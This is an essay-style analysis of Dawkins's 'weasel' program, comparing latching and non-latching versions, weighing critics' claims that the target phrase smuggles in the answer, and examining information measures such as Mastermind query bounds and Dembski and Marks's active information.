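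For a phrase of L characters and an alphabet of N, the chance that partitioned search has finished within Q guesses is

(1 − (1 − 1/N)^Q)ᴸ

The term (1 − 1/N)^Q is the chance that a given position has been wrong in all Q guesses. Subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that the position has been right at least once, which is enough because correct letters are locked in place. Raising the result to the power L gives the chance that every position is correct. With N = 27 and L = 28, this chance reaches one half at about 98 guesses, and the average number of guesses needed is about 105.

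The figure of 40 tries in Dembski's 1999 essay was too low even for his own version. By the formula he and Marks later published, partitioned search has about a 1 in 470 chance of finishing within 43 guesses. The chance that three runs would all be as quick as Dawkins's 43, 64 and 41 is about 1 in 5 million. Dawkins's numbers seem plausible only if they count generations, each containing many strings.

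Elsberry compared a free program with a latching one in *Dembski and Marks Are Still Mischaracterizing Dawkins’ “Weasel”* (2008). He ran each version 100 times at every mutation rate and counted the different strings it examined before finding the phrase. At mutation rates too low to make two or more changes per copy likely, the free program needed two to three times as many strings as the latching one. At higher rates, the gap widened to slightly more than tenfold.

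His latching program never finished with fewer than 338 different strings, and he took this as a sign that the published figure of 98 was wrong. A likelier explanation is that he was testing the hybrid, which protects correct letters but still breeds copies at a chosen mutation rate. Most of the wrong letters therefore stayed unchanged in each copy, whereas partitioned search replaces all of them every time.

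Simple arithmetic gives much the same ratio as Elsberry's runs. With 100 offspring and a 5% mutation rate, the average waits for each letter add up to about 40 generations if correct letters cannot mutate and a little under 80 if they can. Most of the difference comes at the end. With one letter missing, latching makes success nearly four times as likely, because a copy without latching usually changes at least one of the 27 correct letters. At a 10% mutation rate, latching makes success fifteen times as likely.

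Musgrave found a much smaller effect in his comparison on The Panda's Thumb. His "locked" runs were only about 20% faster, and the difference was not statistically significant. He tested batches of 100 and 30 offspring but made only four runs per condition, too few to detect a modest difference. His locked version also kept one unmutated copy of the parent in each batch instead of protecting individual letters, so it was not really latching. Keeping that copy stops the score from falling but leaves the other copies as likely as before to lose correct letters. With 100 offspring, where perfect copies are common anyway, it should make almost no difference.

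David Winter's *On the effects of locking weasels* (2009) is more informative because he varied both settings and made 100 runs of each kind. With 100 offspring and a mutation rate of 1%, latching gave a small but statistically significant advantage. At 10% the advantage was large. The two versions performed similarly at rates below about 3%. The version without latching slowed down above 5%, and above 10% it could lose progress it had made. Winter counted generations and Elsberry counted strings, but their results show the same pattern.

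The gap is much wider between a free program and partitioned search itself. DiEb calculated exact averages for several free programs, with the number of offspring and the mutation rate chosen to keep the work as low as possible:

| Program | What it must learn about each new string or batch | Average number of strings tried |
|---|---|---|
| Partitioned search | Which positions are correct | about 105 |
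| One copy, one character redrawn, better string kept | Which of two strings is closer | 2,969 |
| 49 copies, one character redrawn in each | Which of 49 strings is closest | 3,931 |
| 20 copies, 4.1% mutation rate | Which of 20 strings is closest | about 6,500 |

Partitioned search, which locks correct letters in place, is about 60 times faster than the best program that mutates each letter independently without locking. Much of this advantage comes from redrawing every wrong letter at once, a mutation rate that would destroy the correct letters if they weren't locked. Dawkins cared about the comparison with pure chance, which hardly changes whether or not the program locks letters.

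### What latching has to be told

Latching matters to the charge of smuggling because it requires feedback about which letters are correct. Another of DiEb's posts, *On Oracles and Weasels*, treats the scoring function as a black box that the program can query. A program without latching submits a batch of strings and gets back only the best one. It gets no information about which letters are correct, or even how the box ranks the strings. The box could rank them by their longest unbroken stretch of correct letters, and the program could still run without any change to its code, though perhaps more slowly.

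Partitioned search cannot use an answer of that kind, because it needs information about which positions are correct. DiEb compares this to having 28 scoring functions, one for each letter. Elsberry compares it to an old login system on DEC computers, which let an intruder work out which characters of a guessed password were right. The intruder could keep those and change the rest, so a long password was not much harder to break than a short one.

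Dembski and Marks showed how much information a search gains from being told which letters are correct. It could guess a string of 28 As to learn where every A belongs, then do the same with B, and so on. After 26 guesses, it would know any phrase in a 27-character alphabet, whatever its length, without needing randomness.

The second Oxfordensis program never loses a correct letter, even though the only information it uses is which of two strings is closer to the target. It does mutate correct letters, but each copy has only one change, so a copy that spoils a correct letter always scores lower than its parent, and the program discards it. An unbroken record of correct letters therefore doesn't show that a program used information about which letters were correct.

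If Dawkins had used partitioned search, the charge of smuggling would have been much stronger. The program would have protected the correct letters in an unfinished phrase, and Elsberry points out that nothing in biology is known to do this. The machinery that copies a gene has no way to detect that the gene is already right. The example would also have failed in its purpose, which was to show that selection among many imperfect copies can preserve gains without protecting any of them from mutation.

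A commenter on Elsberry's blog thought the question very minor, because neither version finds the phrase without the target in its code. Elsberry disagreed strongly. Branch, who has no sympathy for Dembski, also thinks little of substance depends on the question. Dembski and his colleagues took the same view in a second paper in 2010. According to *William Dembski, Robert Marks, and the Evolutionary Informatics Lab Take on Dawkins’ “WEASEL” Simulation* (2010), they found active information, their measure of the help a search receives, in every version that anyone had proposed.

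Elsberry is right about how the program holds on to partial success, which is what Dawkins set out to explain. But the commenter is right that the version that leaves correct letters free to change also depends on the target phrase, since it ranks every batch against a sentence Dawkins typed in beforehand.

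## What is the objection that the target phrase already contains the answer?

A program that ranks every batch of strings against a stored sentence and then prints that sentence does not seem to have discovered anything. Critics have drawn at least four objections from this: that a person chose the phrase, that selecting by similarity to it is foresight, that nature would not keep half-formed strings, and that the program outputs only what was already in it. Critics often treat several of these as one objection.

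How much damage each objection does depends on the claim it is aimed at. Dawkins used the weasel program to argue that cumulative selection beats single-step selection, but many readers have taken it as a model of evolution. In the conclusion that NCSE quotes, he says that evolution by single-step selection "would never have got anywhere", and that "strange and wonderful" results might follow if blind forces could set up the conditions for cumulative selection. A contributor to the Peaceful Science forum thread *Methinks it is sort-of like two weasels* draws the same distinction, and finds it interesting that critics attack the weasel program but ignore the biomorphs, which fill most of the chapter.

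### A person chose the phrase

Werner Gitt and Carl Wieland raised this objection in a creationist magazine in 1998. As TalkOrigins summarises it, the program is supposed to show what selection can do unaided, but "intelligence is involved in predetermining the target sentence".

The programmer did choose the target phrase, but that makes no difference to how the program runs. Suppose the target were instead 28 characters drawn at random. The program treats all 27 possible characters alike, both when it redraws them and when it counts matches, so the average number of generations is the same for every 28-character target. Cumulative selection would therefore still beat random typing by the same margin.

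A random target would not make the program a better model of evolution, because selection would still steer towards a fixed and distant string, and nature has nothing like that. People write every simulation, and TalkOrigins replies that a simulation of evolution has to simulate fitness somehow, so a programmer's choice makes the model worse only when it has no counterpart in nature.

### The program looks ahead

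David Berlinski's *The Deniable Darwin* (1996), an essay in the magazine *Commentary*, gives the fullest version of the charge that the program relies on foresight. It retells the typing joke with a Head Monkey, who inspects what the other monkeys have typed and saves whatever is closest to the phrase. He can do this only because he knows the phrase. Berlinski asks how a blind process could represent a target or measure its distance from one. He concludes that deliberate design, which Darwin's theory removed from the explanation of organisms, has returned in the explanation of selection. The program breaks what he calls the "rule against deferred success", under which natural selection may not keep a feature for its future usefulness.

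Berlinski sharpened the point that September in his replies to the evolutionary biologist Orr and other readers who had written to the magazine. One of them had mentioned a textbook version of the program that breeds the phrase BASIC BIOLOGICAL MODELING IS FUN. Berlinski imagines a line of gibberish beginning with B. The computer keeps the B although the line means nothing, so he argues that it must be choosing strings "for what they will be". In 2004 Stephen Meyer, an advocate of intelligent design, extended the complaint to genetic algorithms, which are programs that breed solutions by mutation and selection. In a passage that Thomas (2010) quotes in *War of the Weasels*, Meyer says that they reward "proximity to future function", whereas nature can reward only present function.

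The program counts how many characters in each string match the target now and keeps the string with the most matches. It never calculates what a string might become, so it is not quite accurate to say that it selects for future success. Success seems to come only at the end because a reader values only the finished sentence. Whether that makes the program unlike nature depends on whether a partial likeness can be useful by itself.

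Natural selection can sometimes favor resemblance to an existing pattern without foresight. Berlinski's own essay describes an orchid whose flower looks so much like a female bee that males try to mate with it. If a rough likeness fools a few males into carrying pollen, the plant benefits immediately, and a closer likeness benefits it more. But mimicry is a special case. The earliest light-sensitive tissue had no finished eye to resemble, and Berlinski is right that the weasel program misrepresents how selection usually works.

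Dawkins had said so immediately after printing the runs, so it is odd that Berlinski describes him as accepting the point "without quite acknowledging" it. Orr also agreed that the analogy fails here, and he replaced the target with differences in survival and reproduction. A worm with a patch of light-sensitive tissue leaves a few more offspring than a worm without one, and later a worm that also has a rough lens escapes a few more predators. Neither change requires a plan of an eye. Berlinski answered that he saw no reason to suppose that changes kept only for their immediate benefit could build anything elaborate. His doubt is about biology, so the *Hamlet* example can't settle it.

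Berlinski does catch Dawkins in an awkward position. By Dawkins's own account, the program he could run was not Darwinian, and he thought a properly Darwinian one might be beyond him. But Berlinski concedes the narrower claim, calling the textbook experiment "successful inasmuch as the computer reaches its target" and denying only that its success defends Darwin.

### Nonsense would not survive

Jonathan Witt, an editor at the Discovery Institute's press, makes a different objection in Salvo's *The Weasel Program* (2021). He argues that the program builds on "wholly nonsensical and dysfunctional verbal intermediates", while natural selection tends to remove whatever does not work. For example, the winner at generation 20 of Dawkins's first run, `MELDINLS IT ISWPRKE Z WECSEL`, had 20 correct characters but was useless as a sentence.

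Witt also objects to the distant goal, but that is a separate problem from the meaningless strings. A program could aim at a distant word and still require every step to be English, as in the puzzle that turns HEAD into TAIL. In the book, Dawkins warns about the distant target but does not mention the meaningless strings, so Witt's objection goes beyond what Dawkins conceded.

His point counts against the program as a model of evolution, since the program keeps rewarding strings that have no use outside it. How much it counts against evolution depends on what half-built organs can do. The biochemist Michael Behe argued in *Darwin's Black Box* (1996) that some biological systems are irreducibly complex, meaning that they stop working if they lose any part. In a passage that Thomas quotes, which is not about the weasel program, Behe says that any precursor of such a system that is missing a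 part is "by definition nonfunctional". If evolution had no other way to reach such a system, the right scoring function would give no credit until the last letter was in place, and selection would do no better than the monkey typing at random.

Thomas replies that a precursor may have had more parts than the finished system and then lost the spare ones. In that case it worked all along, and the effect of removing a part from the modern system is little evidence of how it evolved. The eye is a more familiar example. Berlinski reports Dawkins's view that vision 5 percent as good as ours is well worth having, and that Phillip Johnson, a law professor and critic of Darwin, answered that 5 percent of an eye might not provide 5 percent of the vision. Both are arguing about how real organs work, so they can draw on evidence from anatomy that strings of letters don't provide.

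Witt's objection does not affect the comparison between the two kinds of selection. Dawkins's conclusion is conditional. Someone who thinks half-built organs are useless denies that nature meets the condition, but can still accept that selection would work quickly wherever partial success counts.

### Nothing new comes out

In his 1999 essay for Metanexus, Dembski argues that the program can arrive only at the target phrase, which it reaches with a probability of practically 1. He measures complexity by improbability, so a result that was bound to happen has zero complexity. He wants an explanation for specified complexity, the property of being very improbable and also matching some independently given pattern. By his accounting, the weasel program produces only the appearance of specified complexity, while a monkey that typed the phrase by luck would have produced a small amount of it.

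Thomas, writing again in Skeptical Inquirer (2020), calls this game rigged because a method scores lower the better it works. A program that finds the right answer once in about 200 runs scores less than 8 bits (2⁸ is 256). To score the 500 bits that Dembski requires, it would have to succeed only about once in 10¹⁵⁰ runs. An engineer who solved a problem every time would score zero, although Dembski names intelligence as the only known source of specified complexity. His zero follows from how he defined the term, so we learn nothing new about the program from it.

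He has a better argument that does not depend on the zero. In *Why Evolutionary Algorithms Cannot Generate Specified Complexity*, published by Metanexus, he writes that whatever specified complexity comes out of such a program "has first to be put into" the algorithm and its fitness function. In 2005 he more bluntly named Dawkins among the worst offenders for "stacking the deck" with the solution the program was supposed to reach.

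The objection is true of the weasel program. All 28 characters of the target phrase are in the code before the program makes its first copy, so anyone can read the phrase there without running the program. On Darwin's account, evolution produces organs that nobody specified beforehand, and a program that returns a stored sentence cannot show how that happens. Dembski believes a general theorem extends the point to every successful search, including evolution.

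The geneticist Joseph Felsenstein tested the biological side of this with a small calculation in NCSE's *Has Natural Selection Been Refuted* (2007). In his example, one position in a gene is A, C, G or T in equal shares across a population, and carriers of C leave 10% more offspring than the rest. After 84 generations, C makes up 99.9% of the copies. This is a gain of about 2 bits of information, and it increases fitness, which is the pattern that matters in biology. Felsenstein argues that the same process at many positions would produce specified complexity. At 2 bits each, 250 positions would reach Dembski's threshold of 500 bits.

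An objector can say that the environment favoured C from the start, so the population only came to reflect a fact that was already there. Most biologists would accept that as a description of adaptation. This objection is much weaker than the one against Dawkins's code, which contains the whole answer in a single line. Felsenstein's calculation also generously assumes that each position can provide its advantage separately, and the same assumption makes the weasel program so quick.

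Eric Holloway, a computer engineer, makes a milder argument related to Dembski's in Mind Matters' *Dawkins’ Weasel Program vs the Information Life Acquires En Route* (2022). He blanks out words in the cloud scene from *Hamlet* and fills the gaps with random words from a dictionary. No number of attempts will turn the speakers into Elon Musk and the board of Twitter, because the speakers' names are not blanked out. The weasel program has a similar limit, since it can't produce a string of 29 characters. Holloway thinks epigenetics, the switching on and off of genes by influences outside the DNA sequence, also confines evolution within a fixed frame. But he doesn't show that the frame is fixed in living things, and genomes gain and lose stretches of DNA.

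### The monkey has the same phrase

The target phrase that critics object to in the program is also part of the monkey's test, because someone has to compare each of the monkey's strings with METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL to know when to stop. Since both searches use the phrase, its presence can't explain why the program needs thousands of strings and the monkey needs about 10⁴⁰.

Two things do differ. The program gets graded credit, meaning a higher score for a closer string, and each new batch inherits the letters of the last winner. These can be switched on and off separately, which makes four searches, all aimed at the same phrase:

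| What the search learns about a string | Every string drawn afresh | New strings copied from a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Only whether it is the phrase | about 10⁴⁰ tries (the monkey) | about 10⁴⁰ tries |
| How many characters match | about 10⁴⁰ tries | about 8,000 tries (the weasel program) |

The figure of 8,000 assumes 100 offspring and a mutation rate of 5%. Graded credit and inheritance only help here when combined, because every batch starts from scratch without inheritance, and all unfinished strings get the same score without graded credit.

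Dawkins compared only the monkey with the weasel program, so he changed two things at once. Including the other two searches would have made his demonstration fairer and answered the simplest form of the charge that the target phrase smuggles in the answer, because three of the four searches have the phrase and still make no progress.

### Graded credit as the help

A critic can accept every number in that table and still ask where the match count came from. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, reviewing a later book by Dawkins in the London Review of Books (1996), compares a search guided by graded credit to a children's game. The player takes a random step, a helper calls "warmer" or "colder", and the player continues from there or steps back. Fodor was explaining the method, not attacking the weasel program, but his comparison also illustrates the critic's objection. The player's success is unsurprising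 because the helper already knows where the goal is.

Dembski makes the same point with a flat scoring function, which gives every string except the target the same low score, so a program using it does no better than blind sampling. He adds that if the target kept its top score and the scores of all the other strings were shuffled, nearly every shuffle would have the same result.

The objection that the target phrase already contains the answer is the critics' best reply, and it is correct. Cumulative selection needs a scoring function that rises towards the goal, and Dawkins supplied one in the weasel program. But the scoring function is not enough without inheritance. In a game of hot and cold, a player who was moved to a random spot after each call would do no better than the monkey typing at random. Dawkins can still claim that inheritance can build partial successes into a finished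 result, whereas guessing afresh each time would discard them.

Graded credit doesn't always need a helper who knows the answer, either. Someone walking towards a fire in the dark gets warmer as they approach, without anyone guiding them. Orr's worms are likewise supposed to get credit without a helper, by leaving more offspring with each improvement. The weasel program can't show that they do, because its credit comes from matching a phrase that Dawkins typed in.

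### The double weasel

The form of the credit matters too, as Holloway found when he gave the program a second target. In Mind Matters' *Dawkins’ Dubious Double Weasel and the Combinatorial Cataclysm* (2022), he reasons that nature usually has several ways to do a job. Birds, bats and insects all fly, with quite different wings. So he added another sentence of 28 characters that would also do for the cloud, and gave a string one point for each character that matched either sentence in that position. Here are the two targets, with the result of one run below them:

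```
methinks it is like a weasel
it looks like a weasel to me
it hooks it e a wkesel easel
```

Holloway concludes that piecemeal selection ends up between good solutions instead of reaching one of them, and even that the program "shows natural selection prevents evolution from happening".

His search had still succeeded by its own rule, because every character in the third line matches one target or the other, so the string scores 28 out of 28. The targets agree in only three places, the K, the S and the space after them. In each of the other 25 places, two different characters earn the point, so 2²⁵ strings, or about 33.6 million, get the full score. Only two of those are the sentences Holloway wanted. If each of the 25 places is equally likely to settle on either character, a run has about 1 chance in 17 million of ending on one of them.

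Running the program for longer doesn't help, because no string scores higher than the mixture. Holloway says that the second phrase brings back the combinatorial explosion that Dawkins had avoided. But starting again 17 million times would take under a minute on a computer that tested a billion strings a second. At that speed, the monkey would still have no realistic chance of typing the phrase at random.

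The main reply is *Misunderstanding weasel programming*, a post on the Peaceful Science forum. It corrects his description of the original program, but its more important point is that natural selection acts on whole organisms. If a mouse is born with larger ears and darker eyes, selection can't keep the ears and discard the eyes, since that "would require only half the mouse" to breed. Rock pocket mice have evolved different coat colours in different populations without producing a mouse with a tortoiseshell coat.

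The post includes a program that compares each string with each whole sentence and uses the higher of the two match counts. Holloway's mixture has 17 matches with "it looks like a weasel to me" and 14 with the original, so it scores 17 and can still improve. The second target caused no trouble in the printed runs, which used 100 copies per generation. One reached METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL in generation 52, and another reached IT LOOKS LIKE A WEASEL TO ME in generation 44. The code also prevents the score from falling below the parent's, but this makes little difference with batches of that size.

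So the double weasel does not show what Holloway says it shows about evolution, but it does expose a weakness in rules that score letter by letter. Such a rule scores each character independently and cannot take into account that certain characters belong together. This does no harm with one target, because only one string can get the maximum score. With two targets, millions of mixtures score as highly as the sentences themselves, and a search that follows the rule perfectly will almost always end on a mixture, which is why Holloway's program printed neither sentence even though both were in its code from the beginning.

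## How much does the scoring function tell the search?

Critics who say that Dawkins smuggled in the answer seldom say how much information he supplied. Information is usually measured in bits, where one bit is the amount a person learns from a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking out one of 27 characters takes log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits, so a phrase of 28 characters carries about 133 bits. The weasel program starts from a random string and mutates it at random, and neither step depends on the phrase, so all 133 bits have to come through the scoring function.

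### Four scorers with the same phrase

Four hypothetical scoring functions each have METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL stored in their code. A query means submitting one string and getting back one answer.

- The yes-or-no scorer reports only whether the string is the phrase.
- The match-count scorer gives the number of correct letters, as in the weasel program.
- The letter-by-letter scorer marks which positions are correct, which is the feedback that partitioned search needs.
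- The scrambled scorer starts from the match counts and leaves the phrase its 28, but shuffles the other scores once among all the other strings. A string one letter short of the phrase might then score 1, while some piece of gibberish scores 27.

An answer with m possible values carries at most log₂ m bits, and it carries that much only if all the values are equally likely.

| Scorer | Most that one answer can carry | What a first random guess reveals about the phrase, on average | Fewest queries that could be enough |
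|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 bit | about 10⁻³⁸ bits | 134 |
| Match count | 4.86 bits | 1.9 bits | 28 |
| Letter by letter | 28 bits | 6.4 bits | 5 |
| Scrambled | 4.86 bits | about 10⁻³⁸ bits | 28 |

The last column is 133 bits divided by the limit in the second column, rounded up. Real searches can need far more queries. Each query to the yes-or-no scorer can rule out only one string, so the search takes around 10⁴⁰ queries instead of 134. The letter-by-letter scorer can need up to 26 queries instead of 5, because each query tries only one character in each position.

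The scrambled scorer uses the same phrase and the same 29 possible scores as the match-count scorer, but someone who doesn't know how the scores were shuffled learns nothing about where the phrase is from any score below 28. The scrambled scorer is therefore no better than the yes-or-no scorer for finding the phrase, which shows that a program can contain the answer without giving a search usable guidance.

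Biologists call a set of scores scrambled in this way a white-noise fitness surface. *Conservation of arguments* (The Panda's Thumb, 2025) points out that on such a surface, changing a single base of DNA would affect fitness as unpredictably as mutating three quarters of the genome at once. Selection can still find strings with above-average scores. In *Fitness surfaces and searches* (2015), Felsenstein and English simulated a program that starts from a random sequence of 1,000 bases and repeatedly moves to the best of its 3,000 one-letter neighbours. It typically stopped at a sequence that scored higher than 99.98% of all sequences. They consider this far better than choosing at random, but that is true only of a single random choice, since the best of 3,000 random sequences would rank about as high.

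If the weasel scores were scrambled, a program that moved to the best of a string's 728 one-letter neighbours would usually stop at a score of 5 or 6. It would be no nearer to the phrase than when it started.

### Twenty-eight queries or eight thousand?

The minimum for the match-count scorer comes from counting possible answers. Each query has 29 possible answers, from 0 to 28, so Q queries can produce at most 29^Q different records of answers. If two phrases would produce the same record, the searcher can't tell them apart. To identify any phrase with certainty, a strategy therefore needs

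29^Q ≥ 27²⁸

At least 28 queries are needed, because 27 allow only about 3 × 10³⁹ different records of scores, too few to distinguish 1.2 × 10⁴⁰ phrases. This is only a lower bound, and there may be no strategy that achieves it.

With 100 offspring and a 5% mutation rate, the weasel program examines about 8,000 strings, nearly 300 times the minimum, and gains about 0.017 bits per string on average. Most of the difference arises because the program uses the match counts only to pick a winner and then discards them. Identifying the best of 100 strings gives at most log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, per generation. Twenty generations allow 100²⁰, or 10⁴⁰, sequences of winners, which is just short of the number of possible phrases. A program that uses only the winner of each batch of 100 therefore needs at least 21 generations, or 2,100 strings, to be sure of finding an arbitrary phrase.

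The weasel program takes a little under 80 generations, about four times that minimum. That is fairly efficient, given how little of the scorer's output mutation and selection use.

### Breaking the code

A searcher who remembers every match count can do much better. Ewert, Montañez, Dembski and Marks (2010) compared several ways of doing this in *Efficient Per Query Information Extraction from a Hamming Oracle*. A Hamming oracle is a black box that returns the number of wrong letters in each query, which is equivalent to returning the match count. They rated each method by dividing the information in the phrase by the average number of queries needed to find it.

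One of their evolutionary methods works like the second Oxfordensis program, redrawing one character at a time and keeping the better string. If λ of the L letters are already correct and the alphabet has N characters, the chance that a copy is an improvement is

(L − λ)/(NL)

The redraw has to land on one of the L − λ wrong letters, and one redraw in N produces the right character. Adding up the average waits gives DiEb's figure of 2,969 queries for the weasel phrase, or about 0.045 bits per query. Longer phrases hardly changed the bits per query for this method, but larger alphabets lowered them. For a method with a fixed 5% mutation rate, the bits per query declined slowly as phrases got longer and then collapsed, because copies of a nearly finished phrase had too many errors.

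Their best practical method begins by submitting a string of As, then a string of Bs, and so on, to learn how many times each character occurs. It then works through the phrase from left to right, trying the most common characters first. Each test can check two characters at once. For example, if the searcher submits a string of As with a B in second place, a higher match count than for As alone means the second letter is B, a lower count means it is A, and an unchanged count means it is neither. This method extracted about 1 bit per query, so finding the weasel phrase would take roughly 130 queries.

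They also searched every decision tree to find the best possible strategies, but could do this only for tiny problems. Finding a four-letter phrase from a three-letter alphabet takes an average of 3.47 queries, which gives 1.83 bits per query, the highest rate in their results. The computation was already too large for a three-letter phrase from a five-letter alphabet.

The same problem has a longer history as the board game Mastermind, in which one player hides a row of coloured pegs and the other tries to work it out. After each guess, black pegs show how many positions are correct, and white pegs show how many other pegs are the right colour but in the wrong place. *Playing Mastermind with Many Colors* (2012) describes a variant that uses only the black pegs, so each answer is a count of matches, like the weasel program's score. Finding the weasel phrase is therefore black-peg Mastermind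 with 28 positions and 27 colours.

Mathematicians have known strategies for games of this size for years. *Improved Approximation Algorithm for the Number of Queries* (2013) gives a result by Michael Goodrich for n positions and k colours, in which the brackets mean rounding up:

n⌈log₂ k⌉ + ⌈(2 − 1/k)n⌉ + k

For the weasel phrase this comes to 140 + 55 + 27, so 222 guesses are always enough. The 140 is five guesses for each of the 28 positions, because narrowing 27 characters down to one takes up to five halvings. Gerold Jäger and Marcin Peczarski later improved the result for games with at least as many colours as positions. The weasel game meets that condition if the player may also use a dummy character that never occurs in the phrase, which makes 28 colours. By their formula, 141 guesses are then always enough.

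The remaining gap, between 141 and the minimum of 28, comes partly from the early guesses. A guess at a code of length n could in principle reveal log₂(n + 1) bits, but a player who knows nothing about the code will nearly always get few black pegs, and such a predictable answer carries little information. Martinsson and Su (2020) describe this as a bootstrapping paradox in *Mastermind with a Linear Number of Queries*. For the weasel phrase, 92% of random guesses score 0, 1 or 2, so the first guess yields 1.9 bits instead of 4.86.

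Martinsson and Su proved that a player can get past this slow start in a game with n colours and n positions. The player first guesses at random until they have n strings that each contain exactly one correct character and never share a character in the same position. Each string then acts as a new symbol that belongs in exactly one place. To find that place, the player puts the symbol's characters in half of the positions and fills the rest with characters known to be wrong. A black peg shows that the right place is in that half. Later guesses use what earlier ones revealed, which makes the answers less predictable and so more informative. The number of guesses grows in proportion to n, which is the best possible growth rate, but the proof doesn't give a useful figure for 28 letters.

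All these methods need a memory of past answers and a way to reason from them. A breeding population has neither, so it is unsurprising that codebreakers beat the weasel program.

Ewert and colleagues called evolutionary search "relatively inefficient". The Discovery Institute's announcement, *William Dembski, Robert Marks, and the Evolutionary Informatics Lab Take on Dawkins’ “WEASEL” Simulation*, said they had found this form of search "very efficient at finding its target". The weasel program is more efficient than blind guessing but less efficient than a codebreaker. The announcement's summary leaves out the comparison with a codebreaker, although the abstract reprinted below includes it.

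The paper's conclusion is also a little one-sided, because it attributes a search's success to the information available from the oracle and the efficiency with which the algorithm extracts it, and not to "any intrinsic property" of the algorithm. That efficiency surely depends on how the algorithm works. With the same scorer, a codebreaker needs between 100 and 200 queries, the weasel program needs thousands, and a program that ignores everything but a perfect score needs about 10⁴⁰.

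### Active information

The measure that Dembski and Marks call active information does not count what a scorer returns. It compares two chances of success. Let p be the chance that a blind search finds the target and q the chance that the search under study does. In their 2009 paper, Dembski and Marks define three quantities:

- endogenous information, −log₂ p, which measures how hard the problem is for blind search;
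- exogenous information, −log₂ q, which measures the difficulty that remains for the search under study;
- active information, the first minus the second, or log₂(q/p).

Their example is a lock with five wheels numbered from 0 to 9. A thief has time for eight different combinations out of 100,000, so p is 8/100,000 and the endogenous information is 13.6 bits. If the thief learns that every digit is even, only 5⁵, or 3,125, combinations remain, so q is 8/3,125 and the exogenous information is 8.61 bits. The active information is 5.00 bits, one for each wheel, because the tip halves the possibilities on every wheel.

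A false tip makes the active information negative. If the thief hears that all the digits are odd when they are even, q is zero and the active information is minus infinity. A tip that halves the chance of success has an active information of −1 bit.

Suppose the weasel program and the monkey each get 20,000 strings. With 100 offspring and a 5% mutation rate, the program fails in only about one run in a thousand, so its exogenous information is practically zero. The monkey's chance of success is about 1 in 6 × 10³⁵, which makes the endogenous information 119 bits. The active information is therefore also about 119 bits. It would be 133 bits if the monkey had only one guess.

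In *A peer-reviewed article that supports ID . . . or something else* (2009), Felsenstein instead took the ratio of the numbers of tries. He compared 728 tries for the program with 10⁴⁰ for the monkey and got about 124 bits. All versions without latching seem to need more than 728 tries, but the error is unimportant because the measure is logarithmic, and 8,000 tries would still give 120 bits. For the same reason, the measure is a poor guide to how a program works. Partitioned search is about 75 times as fast as this version of the weasel program, but Felsenstein's method gives it only 6 bits more.

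### What the measure leaves out

The 14-bit difference between the two figures for the weasel program, 119 and 133, comes entirely from letting the monkey guess 20,000 times. Dembski and Marks count repeated blind guessing as a source of active information, worth about log₂ Q bits for Q guesses. English objected in his blog post *Work is not information* (2009) that someone who rolls dice 1,000 times instead of once to guess a DNA sequence has done more work but knows no more about the problem. The measure would still count the extra rolls as 10 bits of "problem-specific information". The lock example avoids this mistake by giving both searches eight tries, and anyone using the measure could do the same.

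The choice of baseline is harder to settle. Dembski and Marks assume that, without prior knowledge, every string is equally likely, though they allow that "Other baselines can be used." By their figures, knowing how common each letter is in English reduces the information needed by about 0.7 bits per character. If the baseline were a monkey typing letters at their usual English frequencies, the endogenous information of a typical 28-character phrase would be about 20 bits lower. The weasel program's active information would fall by the same amount, even though its code hadn't changed. They also calculate that knowing how common each amino acid is would supply about a quarter of the information needed to find a particular form of the protein cytochrome c. The baseline determines whether that quarter counts as outside help or as part of the background.

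The mathematician Olle Häggström made this objection to an early draft in the title of his reply, "Uniform distribution is a model assumption", announced in The Panda's Thumb's *Häggström* (2007). The Panda's Thumb's *Another smackdown of Dembski & Marks* (2009) quotes an argument from the Metropolis Sampler blog that scientists judge a model by how well it predicts and describes things, not by how far its probabilities depart from uniform. A uniform baseline is reasonable for the weasel program because Dawkins specified a monkey typing at random on 27 keys, but no comparable specification sets the baseline for living things.

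The result also depends on the choice of target. When Dembski announced the Hamming oracle paper in *New Peer-Reviewed ID Paper* (2010), a reader pointed out that anyone could declare the outcome of a deterministic natural process to be the target and get "boatloads of easy active information". For example, a marble released in a bowl comes to rest at the bottom. If the bottom takes up a thousandth of the bowl's area, the marble's active information is about 10 bits, even though nobody supplied any information about the target. Ewert replied that this fits the target to the search after the event, whereas in a real search the target isn't known beforehand. His rule is sensible, but it isn't part of the definition of active information. Felsenstein and English note that a later version of the theory accepts any set of outcomes as a target, even a set of unusually unfit organisms.

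A recent paper raises a different problem with the target. Chen and Díaz-Pachón (2025), in *Conserved active information*, argue that the measure reports what happens to the target's chances and ignores the rest of the possibilities. For a uniform baseline, they propose instead

log[p(1 − p)/(q(1 − q))]

which includes the chance of failure as well as the chance of success. A positive value means that the system has become more ordered and needs information from outside. A negative value means that it has only redistributed what it had. The value is negative whenever q lies between p and 1 − p, and they call this range mild knowledge.

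On this test, with a single random guess as the baseline, a weasel program that fails once in a thousand runs has a value of about −123 bits. It would count as needing no outside information, even though the phrase is in its code. By a rough calculation, running the same program for about 200,000 strings instead of 20,000 would make failure so unlikely that the value turned positive. Since running the same program for longer changes the result, the test can't be detecting whether someone supplied the answer.

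The most serious difficulty with active information is that it measures an improvement but not its cause. Dembski and Marks use the term both for the information built into a search and for the number that measures it, and call the two uses equivalent. Tellgren pointed out in a 2007 guest essay at The Panda's Thumb, *Comments on Dembski-Marks's "active information"*, that the quantities are simply logarithms of probabilities renamed "information". Dembski defended the double meaning in a 2011 comment at Uncommon Descent, comparing it to kinetic energy, which is both a quantity that physicists measure and something a moving body has.

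The comparison fails because the same built-in knowledge can give different measurements. Suppose two searches for the same phrase each get 300 queries to the same match-count scorer. Goodrich's strategy always finishes, so its active information is 125 bits. The method that redraws one character at a time has perhaps a 1 in 10 trillion chance of finishing, so its active information is about 82 bits. Another reader of Dembski's announcement made this point and suggested measuring problem-specific information by the best result that any strategy could get from the scorer. That would be a better definition, but Ewert and colleagues found that computing it is feasible only for very small problems.

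In the weasel program, the improvement clearly comes from the scoring function, which Dawkins wrote. Ewert said in the same discussion that "the smuggling is in the availability of an oracle", and asked where nature would get a good one. Felsenstein had already proposed that the active information lies in the shape of the fitness surface, meaning how fitness changes between similar genotypes, and that natural selection transfers it into the genome. The surface may be smooth enough for this simply because most physical interactions are weak at a distance. Just as moving a pebble in a garden doesn't rearrange the trees, a small mutation usually leaves most of an organism unchanged.

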